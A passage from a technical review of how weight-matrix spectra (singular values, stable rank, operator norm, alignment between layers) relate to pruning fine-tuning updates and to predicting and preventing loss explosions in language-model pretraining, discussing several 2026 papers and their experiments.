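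Borodin and colleagues also applied the removal method to the weight change ΔW. They decomposed it, deleted its smallest singular values and added what was left to the original weights. Deleting the smallest half of the values caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the 7B model, and the 13B model tolerated the deletion of 70%. But deleting just the smallest 30% reduced the 1B model's accuracy on the mathematics problems by about a tenth.

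If ΔW were random noise in the 2048 by 128 shape of a single head's query weights in the 1B model, the smallest half of its singular values would hold about 40% of its squared Frobenius norm. The larger models' tolerance therefore means that their changes were concentrated in fewer directions than noise would be, or that they contained much that the task didn't need.

This result is compatible with the finding that BERT's smallest singular values become important after fine-tuning, because a direction can be strong in ΔW and weak in W. Suppose W has a gain of 0.1 along one of its singular vectors, and training adds 0.5 in the same direction. The change could be the largest singular value of ΔW, but the new gain is only 0.6. In a matrix like D, 0.6 is still in the smaller half of the singular values, so a pruning method that keeps only the largest would delete it.

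## Norms and spectra as warnings of training failure

While a language model trains, its loss sometimes jumps sharply. Most jumps are spikes that recover within a few steps. In a loss explosion the loss stays high, and engineers usually go back to an earlier saved copy and resume training from there. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, reports 376 spikes in the 450,000 pre-training steps of the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The team rewound that model past its latest saved copy 40 times, by up to 4,217 steps.

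A warning that came early enough would let engineers lower the learning rate or repair the weights before the loss rises. It would also have to be rare in healthy runs. Norms and stable rank are natural candidates, because when training explodes, gradients grow as they pass through the layers.

### Stable rank and aligned layers

Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, deliberately made training fail in a small language model with 24 layers and 5 million parameters. They scaled its starting weights and learning rates to imitate a model of about 100 million parameters. Around step 20,000, the stable rank of the early layers' weights dropped sharply and the gradients began to grow. The loss exploded near step 30,000. Neighbouring layers also became more aligned, meaning that u₁ of one layer's Jacobian came closer to v₁ of the next layer's.

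Their explanation begins with the definition of stable rank, which can be rearranged as

operator norm = Frobenius norm / √(stable rank)

If the Frobenius norm changes slowly, the operator norm rises when the stable rank falls. Matrix D has a stable rank of 250 and an operator norm of 2. If its stable rank fell to 10 while its Frobenius norm stayed at 31.6, its operator norm would be 10. At a fixed Frobenius norm, the stable rank and the operator norm determine each other, so an alarm on one duplicates an alarm on the other.

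The next step concerns depth. A gradient reaches the early layers by travelling backwards through all the later ones, and each layer multiplies it by the transpose of its Jacobian. Unaligned layers partly cancel one another's amplification. Suppose that each of L layers has a Jacobian with an operator norm of at least M, and that each neighbouring pair has an alignment (the absolute cosine between the two top directions) of at least a. Ren and colleagues conclude that

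operator norm of the whole product ≥ (aM)^L / a

The formula has one factor of M for each layer and one factor of a for each of the L − 1 junctions. The table uses M = 1.5.

| Alignment a | aM | Bound for 12 layers | Bound for 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 41 | about 1,500 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The layers have the same strength in every row, so only alignment determines whether the bound grows or shrinks with depth. A lower bound of 0.06 allows the product to be small but doesn't show that it is.

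The bound is correct for two layers, but the proof for deeper stacks has a gap. It applies the two-layer result repeatedly, which requires each layer to align with the product of all the layers before it, while the assumption covers only immediate neighbours. Take three layers with M = 1.5 and a = 0.9, where the outer layers each have one nonzero singular value and the middle layer also stretches a second direction by 1. The formula gives a minimum of 2.73 for the product's norm, but the signal through the second direction can have the opposite sign, which reduces the norm to 2.31. The bound is safe when the top direction dominates every Jacobian. That is doubtful for transformers, because their layers add their input to their output and so tend to pass most directions on with a gain of about 1. Even so, the bound closely tracked the growth of the gradient in the failing run.

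The link between stable rank and the Jacobian is also weaker than in the simple formula. For attention and feed-forward layers, Ren and colleagues prove only upper limits on the Jacobian's norm. A low stable rank raises the limit, but the norm can remain far below it. They present their mechanism as one sufficient cause of failure and don't claim that it explains every failure.

*Transforming Rank* (2026) supports the emphasis on alignment. It compares two network designs whose layers have the same dominant singular value and stable rank. The designs differ only in whether their dominant directions line up from layer to layer, yet they behave differently as depth increases. The paper concludes that no measurement of single layers can predict the outcome. It studies how a network's internal signals lose rank, which is related to loss explosions but distinct from them.

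### Repairing the spectrum

MSign is also the name of the remedy. Every 100 training steps, it does the following to each chosen weight matrix:

1. Record the Frobenius norm.
2. Decompose the matrix into UΣVᵀ and replace it with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1.
3. Rescale the result to the recorded Frobenius norm.

Matrices A, B and D would all have 1000 singular values of 1. C would have three nonzero singular values of 18.3, since the method leaves exact zeros alone. In a real matrix, those zeros would be tiny rounding errors, and the method would make them as large as the other singular values. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their rescaling may amplify small singular values too much when the stable rank is very low.

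They tested MSign on four models with between 5 million and 3 billion parameters. With standard AdamW alone, the two smaller models failed after about 30,000 and 50,000 steps, and the two larger ones after about 2,000 and 3,000. These runs failed even though they used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. With MSign, all four models trained normally, though the three larger ones trained about 5–7% more slowly.

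Ren and colleagues tried repairing only the feed-forward matrices in two models, and it failed in both. Repairing only the attention matrices worked, although repairing both kinds gave better predictions, so the weakness in these models lay in the attention layers. The theory doesn't obviously account for this, because it links low stable rank to large Jacobians in feed-forward layers too.

Any repair interval from 10 to 10,000 steps prevented collapse in the two smaller models. An interval of 100,000 steps failed, presumably because both models collapse long before the first repair. The damage in these models evidently builds up over thousands of steps, so checking the spectrum occasionally would be enough. The larger models failed by step 3,000, so checking every 10,000 steps would be too late for them.

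The repair's success is good evidence that the spectrum of the attention weights contributes to these failures. It doesn't show which feature of the spectrum is responsible, because the repair lowers the operator norm, raises the stable rank and erases all learned differences between the singular values at once.

### Stable rank in healthy runs

Stable rank can fall early in training whether or not the run later becomes unstable, so an early fall is a poor warning sign. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) compares two runs of a 12-layer network, one that stayed stable at a learning rate of 0.0001 and one that became unstable at 0.0002. The stable rank of the weights fell sharply early in both runs and then stayed low. In the unstable run it dropped again near step 85,800, but only as the loss jumped from 4 to 7 and the gradient norm spiked, which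 left little time to act.

The paper also measures the cosine between the weights' top right singular vector and the main direction of the layer's average inputs. This cosine rose early and then stayed between 0.6 and 1.0. The paper proposes a feedback loop to explain this. Inputs lie mostly along one direction, so gradient updates strengthen the weights along it, which makes the layer's outputs and later gradients more concentrated.

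The proof covers a one-layer transformer with no normalisation, a simplified softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) and identical query and key matrices. It also assumes the cosine is close to 1. Under these conditions, the stable rank of the weights drifts down towards that of the inputs. The loop seems to operate in stable runs too, so it can't by itself explain why one run fails and another doesn't. The paper attributes the difference to aggravating choices such as a high learning rate.

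Its remedy, parametric singularity smoothing, acts only when the ratio of a step's gradient norm to a running average of recent ones exceeds a threshold. It then computes the few largest singular values of each weight matrix and makes them more even, leaving the singular vectors unchanged. The number of values it adjusts is the stable rank rounded down, which would be two for matrix B.

The table gives the number of runs, out of three, that became unstable at each learning rate. Query-key normalisation rescales the query and key vectors before the attention layer compares them.

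| Method | BERT, 0.0001 | BERT, 0.0002 | BERT, 0.0004 | GPT-2 Medium, 0.0005 | GPT-2 Medium, 0.001 | GPT-2 Medium, 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient clipping | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Query-key normalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing was the only method that prevented training failure in every setting. BERT also benefited from the higher learning rates, with a final loss of 2.6 with smoothing at the highest rate, compared with 3.0 for the unprotected model at the lowest. GPT-2 could train at the highest rate with smoothing, but its loss was 4.5 there, compared with 3.8 at the lowest rate. The largest test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the paper lists the lack of industrial-scale tests as a limitation.

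In these experiments, none of the unprotected runs failed at BERT's lowest learning rate, yet smoothing still activated on about 0.03% of steps, so most of those activations were probably false alarms. They did little harm, because a smoothing step takes only about two and a half times as long as an ordinary one, and total training time rose by 0.21% even at a high learning rate. Smoothing also restored runs that had already exploded. A crude detector can therefore be good enough to trigger a quick repair, but an alarm that makes engineers discard thousands of steps needs to be much more accurate.

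It is also possible to limit the operator norm continuously and do without a detector. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) does this for models that store each weight matrix as a product PQ of two thin matrices. An update changes the product by

ΔP Q + P ΔQ + ΔP ΔQ

If both updates have operator norm η, the first two terms add at most η times the sum of the operator norms of P and Q. The method, Spectron, makes each update's singular values equal and shrinks the updates as that sum grows. This limits how fast the operator norm of the product can increase.

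### The signs of the alignment

*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* argues that scalar measures such as norms and stable rank give late and ambiguous warnings. It proposes monitoring the distribution of cosines between each of a layer's inputs in a batch and the leading right singular vector v₁ of the layer's weight matrix. In a healthy layer, some cosines are positive and some negative. The warning sign is a collapse in which nearly all of them have the same sign.

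A gradient step changes σ₁ in proportion to (u₁·g)(v₁·h), where h is the input and g is the output gradient. The sign of v₁·h might matter because the contributions of different examples can cancel when it varies. If the sign is always the same, one source of cancellation is gone and σ₁ can grow steadily.

The paper tests the idea on two models made to fail in training. The first is a 12-layer GPT-2 model with a known instability that appears when a fast implementation of attention runs in 16-bit arithmetic. In the key matrix of its second layer, the average cosine fell below −0.2 by step 6,671. The operator norm of that layer's weights looked abnormal around step 8,000, and the loss exploded near step 11,000. The second is a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, trained at five times the learning rate of its stable counterpart. Its average cosine reached about −0.2 by step 76, and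 its loss exploded near step 647.

The scalar measures behaved inconsistently between the two cases:

| Measure | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator norm of the weights | 7.5 is normal | about 2.5 precedes failure |
| Operator norm of the gradient | falls from 0.08 to 0.01 before failure | about 0.01 in both runs |
| Largest activation | 20 is normal | 20 signals failure |
| Stable rank | about 9 in both runs | about 400 in the failing run until a late drop; 437 to 433 in the stable run |

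These figures show that no fixed threshold works for every model. They are weaker evidence against comparing a measure with its own recent history, as the smoothing method does with the gradient norm. In the GPT-2 run, the operator norm gave about 3,000 steps of warning, though there was a stable run to compare it with.

The evidence for the alignment measure also has weaknesses. The researchers used the operator norm to find the unstable layers and only then measured the alignment there. Someone monitoring a new run wouldn't know which matrices to watch, and watching all of them would make a false alarm more likely. The theorem that links alignment to a growing operator norm covers plain stacks of ReLU layers and assumes that inputs lie almost entirely along v₁. An input whose cosine with v₁ is −0.2 has only 4% of its energy in that direction.

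The alarm might also sound constantly in healthy networks. The smoothing paper measured cosines of 0.6 to 1.0 between a layer's average input and v₁, and at those values most inputs probably fall on the same side of v₁, which would trigger the alarm. The two papers studied different models and layers, so only a direct test could settle this. The alignment paper has just one stable run for each failure, too few to estimate how often healthy layers become one-sided.

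### Counting false alarms and causes

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition and tested two warning rules that use only the loss history. The first uses roughness, the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in the log loss divided by the standard deviation of the log loss. The second estimates how many independent quantities would be needed to produce the recent loss curve. The roughness rule warned of all 23 spikes and the second rule of 22, each with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates.

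At that rate, a run of 450,000 steps would produce about 110 false alarms, whereas the K2-Horizon team rewound its largest model 40 times. Spikes in toy networks may not resemble those in large models, but a measure that requires singular vectors should still have to outperform a rule that uses only the loss, which every training run records anyway.

An alarm on the Frobenius norm, tuned on failures from high learning rates, could easily miss failures from bad data. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) caused explosions in 540-million-parameter models by raising the learning rate or by inserting random tokens into the training text, with 20 random seeds for each setting. In the failures caused by the learning rate, the weights had grown large, and the highest attention score before softmax exceeded about 4,000 by step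 1,000. In the failures caused by noise, the weights were much smaller and the corresponding threshold was about 1,800.

Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes exploded and sometimes didn't, so comparing one failing run with one stable run gives only weak evidence for any warning sign. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding layers made explosions far more likely, but widening them had little effect. This is consistent with amplification compounding from layer to layer, as in the Jacobian bound, though they didn't measure alignment.

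*K2-Horizon* tests the gradient norm as a warning at full scale. The monitor on the largest model uses only the loss, but the team later checked whether the gradient norm had risen before spikes. Each standard deviation of increase in the log gradient norm in the last ten steps before a spike nearly doubled the odds of one. Increases 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably change the odds. The team thinks the late rise may be part of the spike itself.

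One episode suggests that training can be in trouble before the loss rises. Around step 199,555 the loss jumped to about 18, twenty times its usual level, and the monitor restarted training from the copy saved at step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked at nearly the same place. The team then retrained from step 196,000, and the model passed that point, as did four later attempts that started at step 199,500. The spikes returned a few hundred steps further on. Comparing the singular values and vectors of the copy that kept failing with those of a copy that got through would test whether the weights already contained a warning.
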